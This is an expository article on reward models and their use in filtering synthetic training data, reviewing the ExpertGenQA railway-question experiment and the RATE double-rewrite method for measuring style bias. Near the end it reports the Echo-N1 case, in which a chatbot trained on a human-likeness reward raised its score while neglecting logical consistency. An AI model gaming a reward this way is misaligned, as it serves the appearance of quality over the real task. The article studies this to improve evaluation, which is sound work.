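# Reward model scores for human-sounding rewrites of synthetic instructions

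## How reward models score text and why they are used to filter synthetic data

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of text. A higher score represents a response that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

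Reward model scores are also used to filter synthetic data. Language models now write much of the text that other language models train on, and the people who produce this text need a way to remove the bad examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering among the established uses of reward models. This use makes sense only if higher-scoring data is better, and there is reason to doubt that it always is. *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewording machine-written questions to sound human raised their scores sharply, although the rewording was meant to leave the content unchanged.

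### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators read each prompt with its two responses and rated their preference on a six-step scale, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

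The annotators disagreed a good deal. Their raw judgements scored 0.489 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and discarded pairs where even those three diverged widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised agreement to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. A reward model trained on this set therefore learns mostly from fairly clear cases.

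To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the formula becomes:

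P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and a difference of zero gives 50%.

Developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score r. They then train the whole model on preference pairs with the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is small when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one (about 0.05 if it is 3 points higher) and large when it scores lower (about 3.05 if it is 3 points lower). Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

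This calculation uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss does not set a common baseline for scores on different prompts. It also does not include the reason a response was preferred. If preferred responses in the training set tend to be correct, but also tend to be longer or to contain tidy lists, giving higher scores for any of these features lowers the loss.

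### Ratings and judges

Annotators can also rate responses individually instead of comparing them. Before Nvidia added the preference pairs to its HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In regression training, developers train a reward model to predict such ratings directly by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the resulting scores have a fixed meaning. On the helpfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a 4 stands for a perfectly helpful answer and a 0 for an unhelpful one.

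Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses, using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The best regression model scored 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. The choice of method made little difference to accuracy, as long as the Bradley–Terry training also used the recorded strength of each preference. Combining the two kinds of data helped. A model trained first on ratings and then on pairs reached 93.7%, and a further adjustment of its weights raised this to 94.1%. Nvidia released a model from this work as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

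An LLM judge is a general language model that is prompted to compare or rate texts, without special training. The best-known prompt, from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth of two answers, disregard their order and length, and briefly explain its comparison before naming a winner. Other prompts ask for an absolute rating of a single text. Generative reward models fall between LLM judges and classic reward models. As *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes them, they first write a critique of a response and then derive a score from it.

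The advantage of judges is that a person can read their reasons. They cost more to run, since a written comparison can take hundreds of tokens, while a reward model needs about as much computation as generating a single token. They have also tended to be less accurate. On RewardBench in 2024, GPT-4o scored 86.7% and Nvidia's model scored 94.1%. The gap was smaller a year later on the harder RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the one correct response among four in most categories. The best reward model scored 84.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge, although Gemini was well ahead in mathematics, with 89.8 against 77.6 (Malik et al.).

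### Why makers of synthetic data want a cheap score

A synthetic instruction is a question or task written by a language model for use as training data. Developers use them partly because human-annotated data are scarce. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on cheaper data generation, attributes the shortage to privacy constraints, the need for domain expertise and the price of annotation. Synthetic data are also easier to revise. Fine-tuning datasets have grown accordingly, from 52,000 examples in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to over a million in later collections such as Tülu 3.

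The basic method, Self-Instruct, is to show a language model a few human-written instructions and ask for more like them. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) added a planning step in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, where the model analyses the examples and makes a plan before writing the new instruction. They note that the strongest models still produce some instructions that are badly defined, unanswerable or useless for training.

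Developers can filter synthetic math problems fairly directly. Yu and colleagues had the model write a target answer along with each problem, then solve the problem several times from scratch, and they discarded the problem if the most common answer did not match the target. Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no answer to match. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), developers commonly use reward models as automatic filters where no ground truth exists and manual annotation would cost too much.

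The most trustworthy way to find out whether a dataset is good is a downstream test, in which a model is trained on the data and its performance is measured. These tests can take a lot of computation. For the main comparisons in *FineInstructions*, which aimed to replace ordinary pre-training text with synthetic instructions and answers, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained eight models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a corpus of about 23 billion or 300 billion tokens. Repeating that for every small change in a data recipe is impractical. In the railway study, Shahgir and colleagues used a far smaller test, fine-tuning a retrieval model (a model that finds the passage relevant to a query) with about 150 million parameters. They call this the most accurate measure of their questions' value, but still consider it impractical for regular use during development.

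Score filtering can avoid the expense. A reward model or judge scores every item, and the data maker keeps those above a threshold or in a top fraction. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting synthetic data, points out that the cut-off needs tuning.

The FineInstructions pipeline is a good example of current practice. Patel and colleagues collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums, search engines and other sources, and turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks for the specific subject. For each document in a large web corpus, their system retrieved templates that the document could fill, completed them, and composed answers mostly from excerpts of the document. Flow Judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, then rated each instruction-answer pair from 1 (the answer misses the topic) to 5 (the answer addresses the query without padding, vagueness or repetition).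 The pipeline kept pairs rated 4 or more, and the published dataset holds more than a billion pairs.

Unlike many data makers, they also trained models on unfiltered data to see what the filter contributed. They conclude that it helped overall, and most of all on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares two systems' answers head to head. The detailed numbers are more mixed:

| Measure | Smaller corpus (23B tokens), unfiltered → filtered | Larger corpus (300B tokens), unfiltered → filtered |
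|---|---|---|
| MixEval, standard (accuracy, %) | 30.1 → 31.7 | 33.3 → 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard (accuracy, %) | 20.2 → 19.2 | 21.8 → 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (score out of 10) | 2.6 → 2.8 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval: filtered against unfiltered (win rate, %) | 46.5 | 61.4 |

On the larger corpus, filtering improved scores on both benchmarks in which a language model grades answers without a reference answer. Scores on MixEval, where the grader has a reference answer, hardly changed. On the smaller corpus, the model trained on filtered data narrowly lost the direct comparison. Filtering by a judge may well have removed bad data, but it may also have selected the kind of text that other judges rate highly. These results cannot separate the two effects.

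### Rating questions with a model of answers

Flow Judge rated instructions and answers together, using a rubric that is mainly about the answer. As the rubric is worded, a trivial question with a direct answer could earn a 5. This did less harm in FineInstructions than it might elsewhere, because the templates came from real users' queries. Many data makers instead have machine-written questions, often without answers, and want to know which ones are worth keeping.

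Reward models are poorly prepared to judge questions. Shahgir and colleagues observe that their training generally teaches them to evaluate responses to questions, not the questions themselves. Each preference pair compares a good and a bad answer to the same question, so even when the question is foolish, the model learns only about the answers. A data maker can still score a question directly with the reward model, or generate several answers to it and use their scores as indirect evidence of the question's quality. Direct scoring gives the model a kind of text it was not trained to rank, so the score may depend on whatever general features it has learned to associate with good responses.

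Surface style is an obvious candidate. Here it means the wording, tone, length and formatting of a text, to the extent that these can change without changing the content. Content is what the text asks or asserts. For a question, that means the facts it presupposes and the information that would count as an answer. People who work with reward models draw the line between style and content in different places.

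HelpSteer2 annotators, for example, were told to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were to give the strongest preference, "much better", when only one answer was correct, but also when two answers differed greatly in readability and formatting. In one worked example, two correct explanations of photosynthesis differ mainly in presentation and in a few additional facts, and the better-presented one is rated slightly better. A reward model trained on such data should respond to presentation, because the annotators were told to treat it as part of quality.

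Wang and colleagues nevertheless believe their annotators focused on substance. They had a language model classify the reasons annotators gave, and it found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them. That category covered qualities such as friendliness, politeness and humour. The researchers counted "well written" separately, among the qualities close to their own rating scales, and it appeared in 38.0% of the reasons. Conciseness appeared in 19.7%. How much style influenced these preferences depends on which of these qualities count as style.

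Shahgir and colleagues use "style" for both the wording of a question and its type, such as a request to define a term or a scenario that calls for a ruling. Under the definition above, changing the type changes the content, because a different answer would satisfy the question. Changing the wording can also change the content. Railway regulations use a specialised vocabulary in which, the researchers note, subtle distinctions have regulatory consequences. If a rewrite replaces a defined term with an everyday word, the question may sound more natural but have a slightly different meaning.

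## The railway-regulation experiment

Shahgir and colleagues mainly wanted to generate questions that railway professionals would find useful. They needed a quick way to compare question sets while developing their method, and they tried reward scores as one measure.

### Three sets of questions

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sets and enforces safety standards for US railways. The researchers collected 43 of its regulations and guidelines, totaling 1,158 pages, and extracted 147 questions and answers that experts had written for the FAQ sections. Many came from the FRA's guide to preparing accident reports. The FAQs did not cite the rules behind their answers, so the researchers searched the documents by hand for the passage that answered each question.

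The researchers sorted the expert questions into three types. The first type is about applying a policy, such as deciding whether an injury is work-related when the employee works from home. The second describes an incident and requests a ruling, such as whether a railway must report an injury to a driver who hit a signal stand when no train was present. The third is about what a term means. A later version of the paper adds that the experts often write in the first person, like someone with a problem at work.

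GPT-4o then generated new questions from the same documents by three methods:

- **MDCure.** *MDCure* (2024) describes a pipeline for generating instructions that draw on several documents at once. It uses no human-written examples. Some of its prompts ask for a question that needs a whole cluster of related documents, some combine restrictions such as question type and answer length, and some start from snippets of two similar documents. Its templates include short search phrases, which explains questions like "Railroad injury and illness reporting conditions?"
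- **Few-shot prompting.** GPT-4o saw ten expert questions, picked at random, and wrote a new one.
- **ExpertGenQA.** This is the researchers' own method. GPT-4o first listed the topics in a passage. It then wrote a question on each topic in turn, following ten expert examples of a single type.

The researchers removed near-duplicates by comparing bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. They kept only one of any two questions that shared more than 30% of the bigrams in whichever question had fewer. This left 8,030 questions from MDCure, 3,658 from few-shot prompting and 7,140 from ExpertGenQA.

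The MDCure set had also been filtered. The researchers scored the pipeline's output with its own reward model, MDCureRM, and kept only the highest-scoring half.

### Rewriting and scoring

To make the synthetic questions sound human, the researchers gave GPT-4o one question at a time with a set of examples, and asked it to paraphrase the question to "match the style of the examples" without changing the meaning or the answer. The examples were presumably expert questions, though the paper does not say. "Human-like" in this experiment therefore means something like the style of a railway FAQ, which is much narrower than human writing in general.

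GPT-4o had to preserve the answer without seeing the passage that the question and answer came from, because the prompt did not include it.

The researchers then scored the questions with two reward models, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Both models take as input a conversation that ends with an assistant's reply, so the scoring template presents each question as a reply to a user who has supplied the passage and asked for a question based on it. The template opens with a standard description of a chat between a curious user and a helpful, detailed and polite assistant.

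This is a reasonable way to use a model trained to score responses. However, the request is only for "a question", with no mention of experts, difficulty, or training a search system. The template gives a reward model no indication that a useful question should be specific to its passage, and a fluent, natural question is arguably a good response to the request as written.

### What happened to the scores

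Shahgir and colleagues published the results as box plots, which show the median and spread of each group's scores, and gave no table of averages. Under Nemotron, rewriting sharply raised the scores of all three synthetic sets, and the rewritten questions scored higher than the experts' own. Skywork's scores also rose sharply.

The difference between originals and rewrites is the more reliable of the two findings. A question and its rewrite respond to the same request about the same passage, and reward models are trained to compare responses to the same prompt. The expert questions are about different passages. According to Nvidia's documentation for the reward model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024), a higher score means higher quality only among responses to the same prompt. Some of the gap between the rewrites and the expert questions could therefore come from the passages.

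If that gap is real, it is a little odd, because a reward model that simply favoured the experts' style should give the experts' own questions high scores. But the expert questions are often untidy. One quotes half a sentence of the regulations, trails off in an ellipsis, and then asks what a phrase in it means. GPT-4o may have copied the experts' style without the untidiness, in which case the scores reflect polish as well as human-sounding wording.

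GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the rewrites, so a preference for its writing over other people's cannot explain why the rewrites scored higher. But the rewrites had passed through the model an extra time, which alone could have improved the grammar or removed clutter. The railway study had no second rewrite as a control, so it cannot separate the effect of the extra pass from that of the change in style.

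It is also unclear which part of the style mattered. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on differing preferences, separates style into dimensions such as formality, conciseness and technicality. An instruction to match a set of examples can change all of these together. An MDCure search phrase rewritten as an FAQ question would probably become longer, less technical and more conversational.

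### GPT-4o as a judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the questions, using a judge prompt from MDCure with six criteria. They published these ratings only for the original questions, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4o also rates human-sounding rewrites higher. The paper's main text nevertheless mentions the ratings alongside the reward models as evidence of the same bias.

| Source of questions | Plain average of the six | Relevance | Coherence and factuality | Creativity | Context integration | Relations within the document | Complexity |
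|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.65 | 4.44 | 4.23 | 2.99 | 3.32 | 3.62 | 3.32 |
| MDCure | 3.67 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.47 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Few-shot | 3.78 | 4.49 | 4.33 | 3.11 | 3.48 | 3.81 | 3.44 |
| ExpertGenQA | 3.76 | 4.48 | 4.31 | 3.16 | 3.43 | 3.66 | 3.52 |

The averages differ by only 0.13, and the experts' average is the lowest. This may be partly because the prompt was written for a different task. MDCure's criteria reward questions that combine information from several places, but an FAQ question about one rule can be very useful without doing so.

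GPT-4o rated few-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA slightly above MDCure, which agrees with the retrieval results below. It rated the first two about equally, although their retrieval results differ more.

### The retrieval test

For the downstream test, the researchers fine-tuned a small retrieval model on each set of original questions. The model converts questions and passages into vectors, and the cosine similarity between two vectors measures how well they match. Training used batches of 64 question-passage pairs. Each question had one correct passage, and the passages belonging to the other questions in the batch counted as incorrect. The loss for a question q is:

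loss = −log [ e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, dᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity, d⁺ is the correct passage, the dᵢ⁻ are the incorrect ones, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1, that magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose the correct passage has a similarity of 0.6 and the only incorrect passage has 0.5. Dividing the difference by τ gives 1, so the correct passage gets a probability of sigmoid(1), or about 73%. With a single incorrect passage, this is the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, applied to passages instead of responses.

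A question is useful for this training if it matches only its own passage. One MDCure question is "What must be submitted for FRA review?" Many parts of a rulebook could answer it, and if one of them is in the same batch, the loss counts a valid answer as wrong.

The researchers tested each model on the 147 expert questions. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the correct passage first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the model ranks it in the top five.

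| Retrieval model | Training questions | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no fine-tuning | none | 23.96 | 55.73 |
| Small model, MDCure | 8,030 | 27.60 | 53.65 |
| Small model, few-shot | 3,658 | 31.11 | 60.50 |
| Small model, ExpertGenQA | 7,140 | 36.98 | 77.08 |
| NV-Embed-V2 (about 45 times larger), no fine-tuning | none | 29.17 | 60.94 |

ExpertGenQA gave the best result on both measures, with a large lead in top-5 accuracy. The paper's headline gain of 13.02 percentage points in top-1 accuracy is relative to the small model before fine-tuning. The conclusion of the March 2025 version wrongly describes this as the gain over the best competing model. The gain over few-shot prompting was 5.87 points.

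That smaller gain amounts to about nine questions out of 147. With a test this small, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, and the researchers did not report repeated training runs, so the order of neighbouring methods in the table is uncertain. The percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of questions (36.98% of 147 is 54.4), and the paper does not explain why.

The training sets also differed in size, which complicates the comparison. ExpertGenQA produced almost twice as many questions as few-shot prompting, which may account for some of its advantage. Quantity cannot explain all the results, however, since MDCure produced the most questions but improved top-1 accuracy the least and slightly lowered top-5 accuracy.

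### Did the rewrites deserve higher scores?

Shahgir and colleagues conclude from the Skywork results that reward models "are not suitable for judging synthetic instruction quality". They argue that rewriting left the content unchanged, so a large rise in score must come from a bias towards style. They add that the scores did not follow the differences between the generators in the retrieval test.

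The experiment did not include training a retrieval model on the rewritten questions. The reward models' higher scores are misleading if the rewrites are no better as training data than the originals, but at least partly justified if they are better.

The human-sounding rewrites might be better training questions. The test questions are expert FAQs, and a model trained on questions in the same style could well match them to passages more easily. Few-shot prompting copied that style and beat MDCure on top-1 accuracy with fewer than half as many questions. But the two methods also differed in other ways, including the kinds of question they produced, so this result is only a hint that style helps. The wording of training questions still matters if the eventual users will write in the same way.

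The test also favoured few-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA over MDCure. Those two methods took their examples from the same 147 expert questions that made up the test set, while MDCure did not use the expert questions. The researchers removed generated questions that shared too many bigrams with a test question, which catches near-copies but not questions that ask about the same point in different words.

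The researchers could have settled much of this by training the small model on the three rewritten sets, which would have taken three more fine-tuning runs of a kind they had already done. If accuracy had stayed the same while the reward scores jumped, their case would be strong.

The researchers also didn't check that the rewrites kept their meaning, relying instead on GPT-4o to follow its instructions. For example, one question in the ExpertGenQA set asks which criteria define a "significant injury". A hypothetical FAQ-style rewrite is "How badly does someone have to be hurt before we need to report it?" This sounds more like a person at work, but it asks when to report an injury instead of how the rules define a category, so the answers may differ. Rewriting may also make a question clearer, because GPT-4o has to choose one meaning when it turns a vague search phrase into a full sentence.

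People could check for such changes by answering both versions from the passage and comparing the answers. Without this check, some of the rise in scores could reflect changes in content, whether good or bad.

The claim that reward scores do not follow usefulness rests on a comparison of three generators, which is very little evidence for or against a correlation. The measures that the researchers recommend instead have the same problem. Topic coverage, the share of a document's topics that the questions address, was 62.6% for MDCure, 72.6% for few-shot prompting and 94.4% for ExpertGenQA. Top-1 accuracy ranks the three in the same order, but a measure unrelated to accuracy would match that order by chance one time in six. ExpertGenQA also works through a list of topics when it writes its questions, so its design almost guarantees high coverage.

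The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the questions by the kind of thinking they require, using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from education research. About 39% of the MDCure questions fell into the lowest level, recalling facts, while the expert questions were spread more evenly. This difference has little to do with wording and is a plausible reason for MDCure's weak result. The researchers separately tried judging each question by the answers it produced.

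Averages for whole datasets do not show how well a score works as a filter, because a filter chooses between individual questions. The direct test would be to score one dataset, train one model on the top-scoring half and another on a random half, and compare the two models.

The railway study did not run that test. It came closest by using a training set filtered with MDCureRM, a reward model that *MDCure* introduced to filter its own pipeline's output, but it did not also train on the unfiltered set. The MDCure set's weak retrieval result is therefore not evidence against MDCureRM. The scores from Nemotron and Skywork, two general reward models, also do not show how well a reward model built for this kind of data would do.

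### How a filter could choose the wrong question

To illustrate the practical risk, suppose there are two questions about a passage that sets out the deadline for recording an injury. One is so vague that many other passages would answer it, while the other is specific enough that only this passage does. The scores below are invented and assume that rewriting adds 4 points to any question without changing its meaning.

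| Question | Score as first written | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Vague: "What has to be submitted?" | 1 | 5 |
| Specific: "What is the deadline for recording an employee's injury?" | 3 | 7 |

The reward model in this example measures content reasonably well, scoring the specific question 2 points higher than the vague one in either style. Now suppose the data maker has rewritten only the vague question, perhaps because the two came from different generators, and keeps everything that scores at least 4. The filter keeps the rewritten vague question, which scores 5, and drops the better but plain specific question, which scores 3, because the style difference affects the score more than the content difference does.

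The outcome changes if both questions are in the same style. Whether both are originals or both are rewrites, the specific question ranks first, so a filter that keeps the top half makes the right choice. A fixed threshold of 4 would do badly in either case, because it would reject both originals and accept both rewrites.

A style bias this simple therefore does the most damage in datasets that mix styles, as synthetic datasets often do. Even the MDCure set contains both terse search phrases and long, formal questions. Rewriting everything into one style before filtering would solve the problem only if it raised all scores by about the same amount. The box plots cannot show whether it did, because they give the spread of each group and do not link each question to its rewrite. If vague questions gained more than specific ones, the ranking could change even in a fully rewritten dataset.

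Given the scores in the railway experiment, someone who used Nemotron or Skywork with this template to filter a mixture of original and rewritten questions would mostly select rewrites, whether or not the rewrites make better training data.

### The later version and newer reward models

Shahgir and colleagues published a revised version in the conference collection Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. It adds a second set of documents, 601 pages of US law and regulation on drones, with 50 expert questions from the Federal Aviation Administration. Top-1 accuracy was 38% (19 of 50 questions) before fine-tuning, 42% (21) after training on few-shot questions and 48% (24) after training on ExpertGenQA questions. The order matches the railway results, but the differences are small, and the drone test did not include MDCure.

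The revision adds no reward-score experiments beyond the railway questions, and the paper still includes no retrieval model trained on rewrites. The revised abstract gives the finding less prominence. The first abstract reported a strong bias in reward models and LLM judges, whereas the revised one mentions only that LLM judges often favour surface fluency. The body of the paper keeps the original claim about both.

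Nemotron and Skywork date from 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently. Some, such as Nvidia's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025), score how well a response meets a principle that the user supplies. In the railway experiment, the principle could be that only the given passage should answer the question. This would fix the vague request in the original template. It might also reduce the effect of rewriting if the model follows the principle closely even when a question is fluent but unspecific. The railway questions would be a good test of that.

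Another approach is to train a reward model on human ratings of questions. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating critical questions about research, did this after finding that leading commercial language models, used as judges, predicted human ratings poorly. Such a reward model has at least been trained on the right kind of text, but its scores could still depend on style if the raters preferred well-phrased questions.

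*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on making chatbots more emotionally engaging, trained a reward model to recognise human-like replies without seeing the context. The reward model performed reasonably well when tested in isolation, but a chatbot trained with it learned to produce natural-sounding language and neglected logical consistency. This reward model was meant to detect human-likeness, so its behaviour is less surprising than Nemotron's. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can raise its score for sounding human a long way without improving the content of its replies.

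## Rewriting twice to isolate the effect of style

When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it usually changes others as well. It corrects spelling, completes sentence fragments and tidies formatting, often without being told to. These changes could account for some or all of the rise in scores in the railway experiment.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to remove this effect, called Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. An attribute is any feature that a text can have or lack, such as being long or expressing a positive opinion. The method estimates how much a reward model's score would change if only that attribute changed. A language model rewrites the text once to change the attribute and again to change it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

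### Three ways to estimate the effect

The naive estimator, which uses no rewriting, is the average score of texts that have the attribute minus the average score of texts that lack it. This estimate is misleading when the attribute often occurs with something else that affects the score. If long answers also tend to be more helpful, a reward model that scores only helpfulness will appear to reward length.

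The single-rewrite estimator avoids this by comparing each text with a rewritten version of itself, but the rewritten version has also had its spelling and formatting tidied. The double-rewrite estimator compares two versions that have both been through the rewriter. With R for the reward score and the same prompt throughout, the calculations for one text are:

| Estimator | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
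|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(original) − R(rewrite without it) | R(rewrite with it) − R(original) |
| Double rewrite | R(second rewrite, with it again) − R(first rewrite, without it) | R(first rewrite, with it) − R(second rewrite, without it again) |

A positive result means that the attribute raises the score. The researchers average the results separately for texts that had the attribute and texts that lacked it, because the two effects can differ. For example, lengthening a terse answer may raise its score more than shortening a long one lowers it.

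One of their examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its quality. GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant, then rewrote the result to start with a vowel again.

| Version | First letter | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
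| Rewrite | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The 2-point difference came from the typos, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked.

Another review begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". To start it with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and on the way back it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The score barely moved (−5.2, −5.2 and −5.1), and the mistake cancels out because both rewrites contain it. But it changed a fact in the review, and a similar mistake in a question about regulations could change the answer.

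### Tests on film reviews

To check the method against a known effect, Reber and colleagues estimated how starting with a vowel changes a film review's score. The true effect should be about zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with an open reward model called FsfairX. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

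This test favours double rewriting because GPT-4o corrects typos on the first pass, leaving little for the second to improve. Other stylistic improvements may build up more gradually.

For the second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a small model that judges whether text is positive or negative. Length should hardly affect its judgment. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews, linking length and sentiment more closely each time, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly from sample to sample. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, so a single rewrite was enough to remove most of the error, although its estimate drifted downwards as the link grew stronger.

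A similar test used a real reward model, ArmoRM, and varied how strongly helpfulness correlated with complexity in a set of 5,148 responses. The true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores is unknown, but it should not depend on which responses are in the sample. The naive estimate increased as the correlation grew stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate changed the least of the three.

### Smaller length effects in real reward models

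The researchers then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

An answer about solid-state drives, from a dataset of explanations for beginners, shows how a second rewrite can shrink the apparent effect of length. The original answer scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its rewrite of that version, meant to shorten it again, scored 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.040, but the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.010, because about three-quarters of the gain remained after the second rewrite.

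Some of that gain probably came from tidying, such as correcting "ssd's" to "SSDs". However, the shortened version is still wordier than the original. Where the original lists "Smaller form factors available", the final version explains that the drives come in smaller sizes than hard disks and suit compact devices. If GPT-4o does not fully undo a change in the second rewrite, the two rewrites differ too little in length and the method underestimates the effect.

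This could also explain part of the shrinkage across the real reward models. The researchers report effects relative to the spread of the scores, which does not adjust for how much the length changed. Their results are good evidence that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but weaker evidence that this bias is nearly absent.

### Why the errors cancel

Double rewriting depends on two assumptions. The first is that incidental changes, such as corrected spelling, raise or lower the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute or the content. For example, a typo must lower the score as much in a long review as in a short one.

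The second is that GPT-4o's incidental changes follow the same pattern whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. For example, it should leave a text equally tidy, on average, in both cases.

Suppose a text's content is worth A points with the attribute and B points without it. The original, which lacks the attribute, gets a further t points for its grammar, spelling and formatting. Any text that has been through GPT-4o gets T points for these on average. The two estimates are then:

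- Single rewrite: (A + T) − (B + t) = (A − B) + (T − t)
- Double rewrite: (A + T) − (B + T) = A − B

The unwanted term T − t is the effect of tidying. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average if the two assumptions hold, the scores are bounded, and the texts are independent samples. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts, so four times as many texts halve the error. The errors cancel only on average, so a single text can still give a misleading result.

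The algebra also assumes that a second rewrite doesn't improve the writing any further. One short answer, about wrapping things in aluminium foil, scored 0.079 originally, 0.095 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.104 after GPT-4o shortened the longer version. The second increase may have come from the shorter length or from further improvement in the writing.

The method can also fail when the first rewrite destroys information. One response in the researchers' data summarised treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o could not recover the lost summary and asked for more details instead, which scored 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate from this example is −0.007, which would imply that being helpful slightly lowers the score.

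### Applying the method to the railway questions

Shahgir and colleagues reworded their synthetic questions in one direction only. Double rewriting would add a return trip:

1. Score the original synthetic question with its passage, using the same template as before.
2. Have GPT-4o reword the question to sound human, with expert questions as examples, and score the result.
3. Have GPT-4o reword the human-sounding version back into the style of the original generator, with that generator's questions as examples, and score it again.
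4. Subtract the score in step 3 from the score in step 2, and average the differences over all the questions from that generator.

The extra work would be cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The three railway sets together contain fewer than 19,000 questions, and their first rewrites already exist.

Rewriting the human-sounding version back into the original style splits the rise in score into two parts. The score difference between the human-sounding version and this second rewrite measures the effect of the style, and the difference between the second rewrite and the original measures the effect of having been rewritten. The table below uses invented scores of 2 for the original question and 6 for the human-sounding version, a rise of 4 points.

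| Score after rewording back | Effect of human-sounding style | Effect of being rewritten | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +4 | Tidying caused the whole rise |
| 4 | +2 | +2 | Tidying and style contributed equally |
| 2 | +4 | 0 | The human-sounding style caused the whole rise |
| 8 | −2 | +6 | The reward model prefers the machine style, but tidying hid this |
| 0 | +6 | −2 | The return trip damaged the question or exaggerated the machine style |

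If tidying caused the whole rise, it would be wrong to say that the reward models give questions higher scores for sounding human. The broader criticism, that their scores depend on wording instead of content, could still be right, because grammar and sentence structure are part of wording. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only how a reward model behaves, without reference to the task it is used for, so it could not show whether the tidier questions' higher scores were justified.

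Tidying probably doesn't fully explain the rise in scores for the railway questions. The film reviews gained from it because the researchers had filled them with typos, but GPT-4o wrote the railway questions and made few obvious errors. Some still needed tidying, such as the MDCure question "Where to download FRA forms and guide?" and an ExpertGenQA question that begins "In Scenario 4", which means little without the source document. But scores rose sharply even for the few-shot and ExpertGenQA sets, where most questions were already complete and grammatical.

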